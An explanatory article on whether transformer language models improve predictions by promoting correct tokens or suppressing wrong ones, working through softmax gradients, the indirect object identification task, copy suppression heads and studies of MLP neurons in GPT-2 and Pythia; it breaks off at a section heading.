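# Suppression of incorrect predictions as a learning mechanism in transformer circuits

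## What does it mean for a transformer to suppress a prediction?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A language model reads a text and predicts how it continues, one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a score for every piece that could come next, and these scores determine each piece's probability. Training can improve a prediction by raising the score of the right continuation (promotion) or by lowering the scores of wrong ones (suppression). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have found parts of trained models that promote right continuations and parts that suppress wrong ones.

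### From scores to probabilities

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Researchers still study GPT-2's internals because the models are small.

The score of token i is its logit, zᵢ, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

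pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. In training, the model gets a text whose next token is known, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly it predicted that token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, which works out as

loss = −z(right) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In this formula, raising the right logit lowers the first term and lowering any wrong logit lowers the second, so either change improves the prediction.

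### An example with three tokens

Much of the research on suppression uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject, which has already occurred twice. The task has stayed in use partly because it is practical. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes that the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and that experimenters can vary the names, places, objects and sentence patterns one at a time.

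The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 0 for the third. The model would then favour the wrong name, and two simple repairs would be to raise the logit of "Mary" or lower the logit of "John".

| Change | Logits (Mary, John, other) | Probabilities | Logit difference | Loss |
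|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 0 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | −1 | 1.35 |
| Raise Mary by 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Lower John by 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1 | 0.41 |

After either repair, the logit difference is 1 and "Mary" is about 2.7 times as probable as "John", so comparing only the two names doesn't show which repair took place. The third token's probability drops to 0.01 when "Mary" rises but grows to 0.09 when "John" falls, because the probability that "John" loses goes to all the remaining tokens in proportion to what they already had. Some of it goes to other wrong answers, so the loss is a little higher in the last row.

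In GPT-2, the "third token" stands for the 50,255 tokens other than the two names. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name (such as "Mary") and the repeated name (such as "John"), and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Yet its average probability was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, so the wrong name has perhaps one or two percent in a typical sentence, and roughly half of the probability lies on tokens that are neither name. Removing "John" altogether would therefore raise the probability of "Mary" only from 0.49 to about 0.50, even though the logit difference could grow without limit.

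In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) guard against this by adding a third name that does not occur in the sentence. Their "three-name margin" is the correct name's logit minus the higher of the other two names' logits. In the table above, the margin is 1 after either repair, since "John" is still the runner-up. With a push of 4 instead of 2, raising "Mary" gives a margin of 3, while lowering "John" gives 2 because the third name has overtaken "John".

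### Logits have no fixed zero

The words "raise" and "lower" are ambiguous here because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting the same number a from every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(−a), which cancels, so the probabilities and the loss do not change. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) gives a short proof. For example, the logits 4, 3, 0 and the logits 2, 1, −2 give the same probabilities. Raising "Mary" by 2 is therefore equivalent to lowering every other token by 2, and lowering "John" by 2 is equivalent to raising every other token by 2. With a vocabulary of two tokens, promoting one would be the same as suppressing the other.

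Changing the zero point doesn't affect whether one token moves up or down relative to all the others. Researchers often fix the zero by convention so that "promotion" and "suppression" have definite meanings. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, shift the logits so that their average is zero. In the three-token example, raising "Mary" by 2 then counts as +1.33 for "Mary" and −0.67 for each of the others, so it is still partly promotion and partly suppression. In GPT-2's full vocabulary, the same increase moves the average by only 0.00004, so nearly all of the change appears in the logit for "Mary", and "promotion" is a fair name for it.

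Some models use soft-capping, which squeezes the logits into a limited range with a curved function before softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every logit before the cap changes the capped logits by different amounts. In those models, the equivalence holds only for the capped logits.

### Where the logits come from

Inside a transformer, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. It starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which read the stream and add their outputs to it without overwriting it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream as the starting vector plus the sum of everything that attention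 and MLP blocks have added so far, a view they take from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary: that token's unembedding direction. The dot product of the final stream with the direction of "Mary" is the logit of "Mary". Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

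z(Mary) = u(Mary)·C₀ + u(Mary)·C₁ + u(Mary)·C₂ + …

where u(Mary) is the unembedding direction, C₀ is the starting vector, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the outputs of the components. (A normalisation step before the unembedding rescales the whole stream, so the terms add up neatly only once its scale for the given text is fixed.) A component whose output has a positive dot product with u(Mary) raises the logit of "Mary"; a component with a negative one lowers it.

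MLP blocks consist of neurons and process each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that activation back to the stream. In the original transformer this function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron whose output vector points against "John" lowers the logit of "John" when active and does nothing otherwise. Newer gated designs such as SwiGLU allow activations of either sign, so the same neuron can raise a token's logit in one text and lower it in another.

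Attention heads move information between positions, using two parts with fairly separate jobs. The query-key (QK) part determines where the head attends. It compares the current position's query vector with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one, then converts the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one. The output-value (OV) part determines what the head writes into the stream for each position it attends to. A head that attends to "Mary" copies the name to the output if its OV part produces a vector along u(Mary), and suppresses the name if that vector points in the opposite direction.

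One well-known copying mechanism is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a head that makes [B] more likely after [A][B] … [A]. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before. The later head uses that record to find a token that followed a previous occurrence of the current token, then attends to it and copies it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head promotes "sat".

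### Direct and indirect suppression

The simplest way for a component to suppress a token is direct suppression, which means writing against the token's unembedding direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical component that always adds −1 to the logit of a duplicated name. In the IOI sentence, it lowers the logit of "John" by 1 and so adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a real case in GPT-2 small, a copy suppression head that attends to an earlier occurrence of a token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit.

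A component can also suppress "John" without directly lowering its logit, by making later heads attend to it less. Wang and colleagues found four heads in GPT-2 small that work this way. They attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and their output there enters the queries of later heads that copy names. The copying heads then attend mostly to "Mary". When the researchers replaced this signal with one from sentences about three unrelated people, attention to the first "John" went up again. Part of the signal carries only the position of the first "John" and would work for any name there, so it doesn't have to point against the unembedding direction of "John".

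Indirect suppression is harder to separate from promotion than direct suppression is, because attention weights sum to one and attention taken from one token goes to others. For example, a hypothetical copying head might add to each name's logit four times its attention weight on that name. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both names gain 2. If an earlier head shifts the weights to 0.9 for "Mary" and 0.1 for "John", the gains become 3.6 and 0.4. This shift would naturally be described as inhibiting "John", but it raises "Mary" by 1.6 as well as lowering "John" by 1.6. The effect would be pure suppression only if the freed attention went to something irrelevant, such as a comma.

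### The basic tools

The logit lens applies the final unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "John" scores above "Mary" halfway through the model but below it at the end, later layers have reversed the order, but the lens alone does not show whether they lowered "John" or raised "Mary". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo.

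Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to a single component, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains. It is one term of the sum above, the dot product of the component's output with a token's unembedding direction. A negative value is the usual sign of direct suppression. The measure misses indirect suppression, which changes what other components write. It can also give false positives. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a four-layer model in which later components erase what earlier ones wrote, apparently to free up room in the stream. A component that erases an old vector may get a negative score for "John" even if that vector was never going to affect the prediction.

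Ablation measures a component's direct and indirect effects together. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text, then runs the rest of the model. If the logit of "John" goes up, the component had been lowering it. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zeros gave noisy results, perhaps since later components rely on the usual output. Even a careful ablation changes later computation. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Changes later in the model make up the other 0.3, an effect known as self-repair.

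In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second text chosen to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of saving a model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then running the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the output of one layer replaced by the saved version. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. For IOI, the second text might have a new name in place of the second "John", which isolates the effect of the repetition.

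Experimenters commonly report the outcome as a logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure but warn that it has the same ambiguity as the three-token example, since it can improve either because the right answer got better or because the wrong one got worse. If the wrong answer starts out ahead, a patch that only disrupts the model can improve the logit difference by pulling all the probabilities closer together, which lowers the wrong answer's probability the most. They advise also checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers.

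### Three questions

"Do transformers learn by suppressing wrong predictions?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. In which direction does training push the logits? The gradient, the set of derivatives of the loss, gives the answer for a single training step, and calculus is enough to work it out. But training changes weights, which many predictions share, so a push on one logit need not produce a component that acts on that logit alone.
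2. What do the components of a trained model do? This is a matter of measurement, and the answer may vary between models, layers and tasks. A model could reduce its loss on "John" entirely through heads that copy "Mary".
3. Which ability comes first? A finished model does not preserve the order in which its parts developed. Dahiya and Blondin therefore work with checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, and test whether the heads that copy a name are already active before the heads that suppress it.

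## Does the training gradient push wrong tokens down or the right token up?

At every step, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the right token's logit up by exactly as much as it pushes all the wrong tokens' logits down combined. How the wrong tokens share the downward push depends on the model's prediction. If the model puts most of its probability on one wrong token, that token receives nearly all of the push. If the probability is spread thinly over tens of thousands of tokens, they share the push and none of their logits moves noticeably.

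### The push on each logit

The cross-entropy loss is −z(right) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and gradient descent moves each quantity against its derivative, the direction that lowers the loss. The first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to the right token's logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just the softmax probability pᵢ. Adding the two and reversing the sign gives the push on each logit:

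push on the right token = 1 − p(right)

push on a wrong token j = −pⱼ

Since probabilities sum to one, 1 − p(right) equals the total probability of the wrong tokens. The pushes on the logits therefore sum to zero, and a step along them leaves the average logit unchanged.

In the three-token example, where the model wrongly favours "John", one step that applies the pushes in full has this effect:

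| | Mary (right) | John | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Push | +0.74 | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| Logit after | 2.74 | 2.29 | −0.04 |
| Probability after | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

"John" receives 95% of the downward push. The full update lowers the loss from 1.35 to 0.53. Only raising the logit of "Mary" by 0.74 would lower the loss to 0.86, and only lowering the logits of the two wrong tokens would lower it to 0.91. Promotion and suppression therefore reduce the loss by nearly the same amount here.

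Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, as an untrained model roughly does. The right token's push is +0.99998 and each wrong token's is −0.00002. The downward pushes still add up to −0.99998, but they are spread over so many tokens that the right token's logit rises while the others barely change.

For a small step, the loss falls in proportion to the sum of the squared pushes. The right token contributes (1 − p(right))², and the wrong tokens contribute the sum of their pⱼ². Because the pⱼ are positive and add up to 1 − p(right), the wrong tokens' contribution can't exceed the right token's, and the two are equal only when one wrong token holds all the wrong probability. If logits could move freely, suppression would therefore account for at most half of the drop in loss. Its share is 48% in the table and 0.002% in the even case.

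Real IOI sentences are closer to the even case than the table suggests. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% and the repeated name one or two percent, so the repeated name takes only 2–4% of the downward push. The share is similar in a model that gets the task wrong. Pythia is a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. Dahiya and Blondin looked at the checkpoint where its 160-million-parameter version most often preferred the repeated name. That name had an average probability of 0.0238, against 0.0118 for the right one. With those probabilities, "John" would take about 2.4% of the downward push, and the rest would fall on tokens unrelated to the choice between the two names.

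A token that is wrong in one text may also be right in another. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, write the gradient for all occurrences of a context together, and each token's term is then the model's probability minus the frequency with which the token really follows. Suppose a context continues with "Mary" 60% of the time and "him" 40%, while the model gives 0.5 to "Mary", 0.2 to "him" and 0.3 to "John". The average pushes are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3. "Him" goes up even though it is the wrong token more often than not. Only a token that the model overpredicts gets a lasting downward push. (Reinforcement learning, which can lower the probability of whole answers that the model itself produced, is a different case and comes later.)

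### From the logits to the residual stream

Logits can't move freely, because each one is a dot product u(i)·h with the same final residual stream h. The chain rule turns the pushes on the logits into a push on h:

push on h = u(right) − Σᵢ pᵢ u(i)

Gradient descent pushes the final hidden state h in the direction given by the right token's unembedding direction minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' unembedding directions, including the right one. It also changes the unembedding directions, moving u(right) towards h in proportion to 1 − p(right) and each wrong u(j) away from h in proportion to pⱼ.

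Moving h changes all the logits at once, so a wrong token can rise. Suppose the residual stream has just two numbers, the first for whether the next token is a name and the second for which name it is, with u(Mary) = (1, 1), u(John) = (1, −1) and u(other) = (−1, 0). If the right token is "Mary" and the model gives "Mary" and "John" probabilities of 0.1 each and "other" 0.8, the weighted average is (−0.6, 0) and the push on h is (1.6, 1). A step of size 0.1 raises the logit of "Mary" by 0.26 and lowers that of "other" by 0.16. It also raises the logit of "John" by 0.06, although the push on that logit was −0.1, and the probability of "John" goes from 0.10 to about 0.12.

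The two names share a direction, so moving h along it raises both. With the probabilities from the table (0.26, 0.71 and 0.04), the push on h becomes (0.07, 1.45). A step of the same size now raises "Mary" by 0.15 and lowers "John" by 0.14. So in this toy model, the model first learns to predict a name, which makes the wrong name more likely too, and only later learns to separate the two.

### How a head could learn to write against a token

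Taking the same calculation one step further back shows how an attention head might learn to suppress tokens. This simplified derivation assumes that the head's output goes straight to the unembedding, its attention stays fixed, the unembedding directions are perpendicular and of length one, and training uses plain gradient descent. It ignores normalisation and later layers. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) analyses a model with one attention layer and nothing between it and the logits, so some of these simplifications are exact there.

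Let x be the attention-weighted average of the vectors the head reads, and let W be its value-output matrix, so that the head adds Wx to the residual stream. The push on W is then

push on W = (u(right) − Σᵢ pᵢ u(i)) xᵀ

The product of a column and a row is a matrix that outputs a vector along the push on h when it receives x. A step of size η therefore changes the head's effect on the logit of token k by η‖x‖² times the push on that logit. In the table's example, if the head attends to "John", the step raises its effect on the "Mary" logit by 0.74η‖x‖² and lowers its effect on the "John" logit by 0.71η‖x‖².

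From one sentence, then, the head learns about as much promotion as suppression, but over many sentences it can learn mostly suppression. Suppose the repeated name is always "John" and the right answer is each of 100 other names equally often, with the same probabilities as before. Each of those names gets an average push of only about +0.007, while the push on "John" is −0.71 every time, so the head retains a rule to lower "John" when "John" appears. If the vectors for different names differ enough, W can hold such a rule for every name.

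Sometimes "John" is the correct next token. Averaged over every text in which the head attends to "John", the push on its logit is the frequency with which "John" comes next minus the probability the model gives it. Suppose the frequency is 5%. In an untrained model the probability is about 0.00002, so the average push is about +0.05 and the head learns to copy. If other heads have learned to copy too strongly and have raised the probability to 0.30, the average push is −0.25, and a head that attends to "John" learns to lower that token's logit. In this derivation, the model must therefore already predict the wrong token before a head can learn to suppress it, because the downward push on a token is never larger than the probability the model gives it.

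The head must also attend to the right place. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) takes the loss gradient at a head's output and computes its dot product with the value vector at each position. Attention scores pass through a softmax just as logits do, so a position's score rises if its value vector would lower the loss more than the head's current average, and falls if it would lower the loss less. Once W writes against names, attention to "John" grows in texts where the model overpredicts "John" and shrinks in texts where "John" is right. The change is proportional to the attention the position already has, so it is slow in a head that attends only weakly to "John".

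The gradient formula doesn't show which component will respond. The heads that copy "John" receive the same downward push and could copy less. A separate suppressing head would be useful if it could detect from the context when copying goes wrong and the copying heads could not, but the formula doesn't show whether that is so.

The first steps of real training are also messier. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyzes a single gradient step on an output matrix in a small model that still attends evenly to all tokens. The step stores spurious associations along with the useful ones, and the predictions stay close to random. The spurious associations may disappear once attention narrows to the right tokens. In practice, the value-output matrix is a product of two matrices, and Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. Learning is therefore slow while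 both are small and speeds up as they grow.

Dahiya and Blondin observed the predicted order, copying before suppression, in three Pythia models. They leave open whether the lack of a wrong candidate to suppress or the training data causes this order.

### How much of the push gets through the output layer

In GPT-2 small, backpropagation compresses the pushes on 50,257 logits into 768 numbers at the residual stream. Godey and Artzi studied how this compression affects the layers below. Those layers get no signal from a pattern of pushes that no change in h could produce, because the pushes cancel to zero.

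They measured how much of the logit gradient vanished in trained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. The part that vanished had 95–99% of the length of the full gradient. The vanished and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. When the vanished part has 95% of the full length, the surviving part has 31%, and when the vanished part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. This is in line with the cosine of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that they found between the surviving part and the full gradient.

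In Llama-3.1-70B, the surviving gradient kept the sign of the push on the token that came next. The pushes on the five to ten most affected tokens became much weaker but still followed the original pattern. Low-probability tokens made up a larger share of the gradient's length than before, mostly as noise. Promotion of the right token and suppression of a few strong competitors therefore seem to get through, while the small downward pushes on all other tokens largely do not.

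To test whether the compression slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters with identical transformer layers and limited the output layer to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The 4,096-dimension model reached the 32-dimension model's final loss about sixteen times faster. A narrow output layer also restricts which probabilities a model can express, so this difference can't be attributed to the gradient alone. Their second experiment better isolates the gradient's effect by using an invented language in which every sequence is a single symbol repeated. A transformer with suitable weights can predict this language almost perfectly whatever the size of the vocabulary. Training worked with small vocabularies, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times. The task requires only copying,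 so the bottleneck can evidently interfere with promoting the right token too.

The unembedding matrix is above the bottleneck, so it receives the full gradient from every token's logit. It can learn to lower a rare token's logit across contexts even when the heads and MLPs get almost no gradient signal about that token.

In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) traced the gradient further back, to the matrices through which attention and MLP blocks write into the residual stream. They defined a prediction subspace, the 50 directions of the stream to which the logits respond most strongly, and measured how much the main directions of the gradient overlap with it. In Pythia-410M, the chance level of overlap between two unrelated sets of 50 directions is 0.049. The measured overlap was near that level at step 64, reached 0.078 at step 256, peaked at 0.242 at step 1,000 and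 then declined. The weights showed a similar pattern, with the prediction subspace holding 2.5 times the chance share of the write matrices' energy at step 1,000 and 1.3 times by the last step, 143,000.

An editing experiment by Ruscio and Thompson suggests that heads keep learning to promote and suppress tokens after the first thousand steps. They took the average unembedding direction of a set of target tokens and halved the write matrices' output along it in every layer. On Pythia-410M this divided the targets' probabilities by about 45 to 60, while random edits of equal size changed them by a few percent on average. Editing along only the part of this direction outside the prediction subspace still divided them by about four. The subspace contains the directions with the strongest overall effect on the logits, and a vector that suppresses one particular name may lie mostly outside it.

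### When right and wrong share a direction

Several groups have studied how well gradients agree. The usual measure is the cosine between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If g(A) and g(B) are the loss gradients on examples A and B, a small gradient descent step of size η on A changes the loss on B by about −η g(A)·g(B). The step therefore lowers the loss on B if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative.

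Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish (2024), in *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, applied this to the two halves of a single prediction. They split its gradient into an attractive part, which raises the right token's logit, and a repulsive part, which lowers all the others. The corresponding pushes on h are

attractive push = (1 − p(right)) u(right)

repulsive push = −Σ pⱼ u(j), summed over the wrong tokens

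They computed both parts for about two million predictions at many checkpoints of six Pythia models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. In the largest model, the overall gradient at h was somewhat aligned with both parts, but much more with the attractive one, and they concluded that raising the right token dominates the optimisation. This is the most direct measurement here of which part matters more, and it is consistent with the bound on free logits, under which suppression never contributes more than half.

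In the four smallest models, up to 160 million parameters, the loss eventually saturated, or stopped improving with further training. These models stalled mainly on tokens of medium frequency, since the most common tokens stop improving early in models of every size. At about the same time, the attractive and repulsive parts at h came to point in exactly opposite directions, and each grew very large while their sum shrank. Mircea and colleagues call this total dissent, meaning that any step that helps through one part does equal harm through the other.

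The 410-million and 1-billion parameter models didn't saturate, but their two parts were also moderately opposed and stayed that way. The opposition in the models' weights was almost complete within the first thousand steps at every size. Opposition alone evidently doesn't stop a model from learning, and its cause is still unknown.

Some of it may come from the choice of origin for the unembedding directions. The repulsive push divided by 1 − p(right) is minus the weighted average of the wrong tokens' unembedding directions, so the cosine between the two parts is minus the cosine between u(right) and that average. Adding one fixed vector c to every unembedding direction adds the same amount, c·h, to every logit, so the predictions stay the same. The total push on h also stays the same, but its two parts change. In the toy model with the table's probabilities, their cosine is about 0.03. Adding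 (10, 0) to all three unembedding directions changes it to −0.98 and makes both parts about eight times as long.

A shared drift of the unembedding directions would thus make the parts of the gradient grow and oppose each other while their sum stayed small. This is the pattern of total dissent, and it would appear without any new conflict between right and wrong tokens. The drift couldn't make the loss stop improving, so something else must also happen in the saturated models. Subtracting the average unembedding direction before splitting the gradient would show how much of the opposition is not due to the drift.

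### When examples work against each other

A model learns from many predictions at once, and these can also conflict. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and found that the loss falls quickly until roughly step 5,000, when its decline abruptly slows. They attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which improving predictions on some tokens worsens them on others.

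Let Δℓᵢ be the change in the loss on the i-th predicted token between two checkpoints, with n tokens in all. They define destructive interference D and average magnitude M as

D = 1 − |Σᵢ Δℓᵢ| / Σᵢ |Δℓᵢ|

M = Σᵢ |Δℓᵢ| / n

and the size of the change in the average loss is then

|ΔL| = M (1 − D)

D is 0 if the loss on every token changes in the same direction and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.6, −0.4, −0.5 and +0.3. The changes sum to −1.2 and their sizes sum to 1.8, so D is 0.33, M is 0.45, and the average loss falls by 0.30. If the third token's loss rises by 0.5 instead of falling, M is still 0.45, but D rises to 0.89 and the average loss falls by only 0.05.

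During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The drop in M slows progress by a factor of 1.5 and the rise in D slows it by a factor of 10, so cancellation accounts for most of the slowdown. The loss surface along the steps also became flatter, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the steps had become too large for the shape of the loss and might have made some tokens overshoot.

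Larger models reach a lower loss before their learning slows down, and they keep improving faster than smaller models afterwards. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of training steps after the slowdown cuts the loss by 0.9% in the 14-million-parameter model, 2.4% in the 472-million-parameter model, and 3.6% in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

This opposition is between predictions in different texts, whereas gradient dissent is between the right and wrong tokens of one prediction. Both can occur on the same logit. If "John" is right in one text and wrong in a similar one, the first text pushes its logit up by 1 − p and the second pushes it down by p. If "John" follows a context 60% of the time, these pushes cancel on average exactly when the model gives "John" a probability of 0.6, which is the best prediction it can make. The gradients of individual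 examples sum to zero at any minimum of the average loss, so strong cancellation may simply mean that the text is unpredictable.

Cancellation is a defect when a model lacks the capacity to treat different contexts differently. Comparing model sizes suggests that this also happens. After the slowdown, gains and losses on individual tokens cancelled less in larger models, which also had more parameters whose gradients had the same sign across examples.

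In 2026, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that language models generalise because gradients shared by many examples lead to solutions that work for all of them. They used the emergence of circuits as a test case and report that the hypothesis can explain it. The derivation above may contain an example of a shared gradient. Every sentence that wrongly favours "John" produces the same push against "John", while the upward push goes to a different name each time. By that reasoning, suppressing "John" would be easier to learn than promoting any particular name, but a general rule such as "copy the name that occurs once" would also be shared across all the sentences.

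### From a gradient to a mechanism

Finding the origin of a specific feature requires following the gradient through the network. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, do this for one position and layer at a time, and they split the gradient by the route it takes. In the IOI sentence, take the residual stream at the second "John":

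- The direct part comes from predicting the very next token, "gave", and passes through that vector.
- The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, such as "Mary", whose attention heads read that vector.
- The shared part never passes through that vector. It still matters because the model uses the same weights at every position.

The repetition of "John" helps little in predicting "gave" but a great deal in predicting "Mary". Any feature that marks the repeat and later helps suppress "John" therefore presumably forms because of the pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient.

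Rofin and colleagues measure this by describing a feature as a direction w in the residual stream and comparing the feature's value during training with its value in the finished model. They define the mismatch as half the squared difference between these values, and the influence of each part of the gradient as the rate at which a small training step along that part reduces the mismatch. They train the model once to get the final feature, then repeat the run with the same random seed and data order, adding up each part's influence.

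They tried this on a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that matter for the next legal moves, the direct part had a clear positive influence (95% interval 2.85 to 12.38). For other squares, its influence was indistinguishable from zero (−4.69 to 2.74), but the model still learned them because the pre-cached and shared parts had a positive influence. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, though simple grammatical features developed just as well without it. For Gemma 2, a Google model too large to retrain, they could only estimate the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training.

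The method traces a feature to a prediction but not to an upward or downward push on the logits. In principle, it could be extended to separate the attractive and repulsive parts, since every route starts from the same pushes, but the result would again depend on the choice of zero.

The optimiser also affects how the weights change. Adam, the most common one, rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Ruscio and Thompson measured the effect on the matrices that determine where heads attend, as they continued training Pythia-410M on ordinary text. The share of the raw gradient in the input's 50 main directions was ten times what chance would give, compared with six times for Adam's step. Predicting the weight change from the raw gradient's alignment can therefore be inaccurate.

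A complete record of every update would not be enough to identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can satisfy the same gradient. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained one-layer models on sequences with ten informative tokens and ten uninformative ones until the loss was close to zero. Some models attended mostly to the informative tokens, while others spread their attention widely and compensated in the value-output matrix. When the query-key part was allowed to learn faster, attention shifted to the informative tokens and the predictions stayed as good as before.

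## Do the neurons and layers of a trained model promote tokens or eliminate them?

A trained model's neurons do both, in different layers. In GPT-2 and similar models, many early neurons suppress the current input token. From about the middle of the network, more and more neurons raise the logits of likely next tokens, but in the last few layers, more neurons lower logits than raise them. Many of the gated neurons in newer models can either promote or suppress tokens, depending on the text.

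### The case for promotion

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether MLP layers promote tokens or eliminate them in two models, a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text (WikiLM). They split each MLP layer's output into one sub-update per neuron, which is the neuron's output vector multiplied by its activation. Ignoring normalisation, a sub-update's score for a token is the amount it adds to that token's logit.

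They then used the logit lens before and after each MLP layer to find two kinds of event. In a saturation event, the model's final prediction moves into first place and stays there. An elimination event is the update that pushes a leading candidate furthest down the ranking. In one example, "cow" falls from first to fifth. From 2,000 texts, they collected 1,184 saturation and 1,909 elimination events in WikiLM, and 1,579 and 1,996 in GPT-2.

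For each event, they recorded the scores that the token in question received from the ten sub-updates with the longest vectors. The averages over all events were:

| Model | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Saturation | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

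The mean scores in elimination events are close to zero, whereas they should be clearly negative if tokens lost first place because neurons lowered their logits. In GPT-2, the ten sub-updates together add about 13 to the logit of a token that takes the lead and about 1 to the logit of a token that loses it, so the losing token presumably falls behind because its rivals' logits rise. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work by promoting tokens.

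The result is weaker for WikiLM, where both means are near zero and the evidence is a higher maximum in saturation events. Also, logits have no fixed zero, so a sub-update that adds 3 to "cow" and 5 to every other token gives "cow" a positive score but makes it less probable.

The lowest scores show that suppression was also present. Even when a token becomes GPT-2's top prediction, at least one of the ten strongest neurons in a layer typically lowers its logit by several points, while others raise it by more. The comparison excludes the other 4,086 of each layer's 4,096 neurons.

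The pattern does not hold near the output, where Geva and colleagues found strongly negative scores for the leading candidate in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM. They traced the extreme scores to 1% to 2% of the output vectors, some of which promote rare tokens and others very common ones. The corresponding neurons are mostly active when the text is at most three tokens long or the next token is obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues interpret the vectors for rare tokens as letting a finished prediction pass through without changing which tokens rank highest.

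They also used promotion to control GPT-2's output. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, switching on ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5% to 30.8%. Banning a list of words reduced it only to 46.9%. So promoting some tokens can effectively displace others. However, the experimenters set these activations by hand, and the model might not use the neurons this way on its own.

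### Neurons that write against the current token

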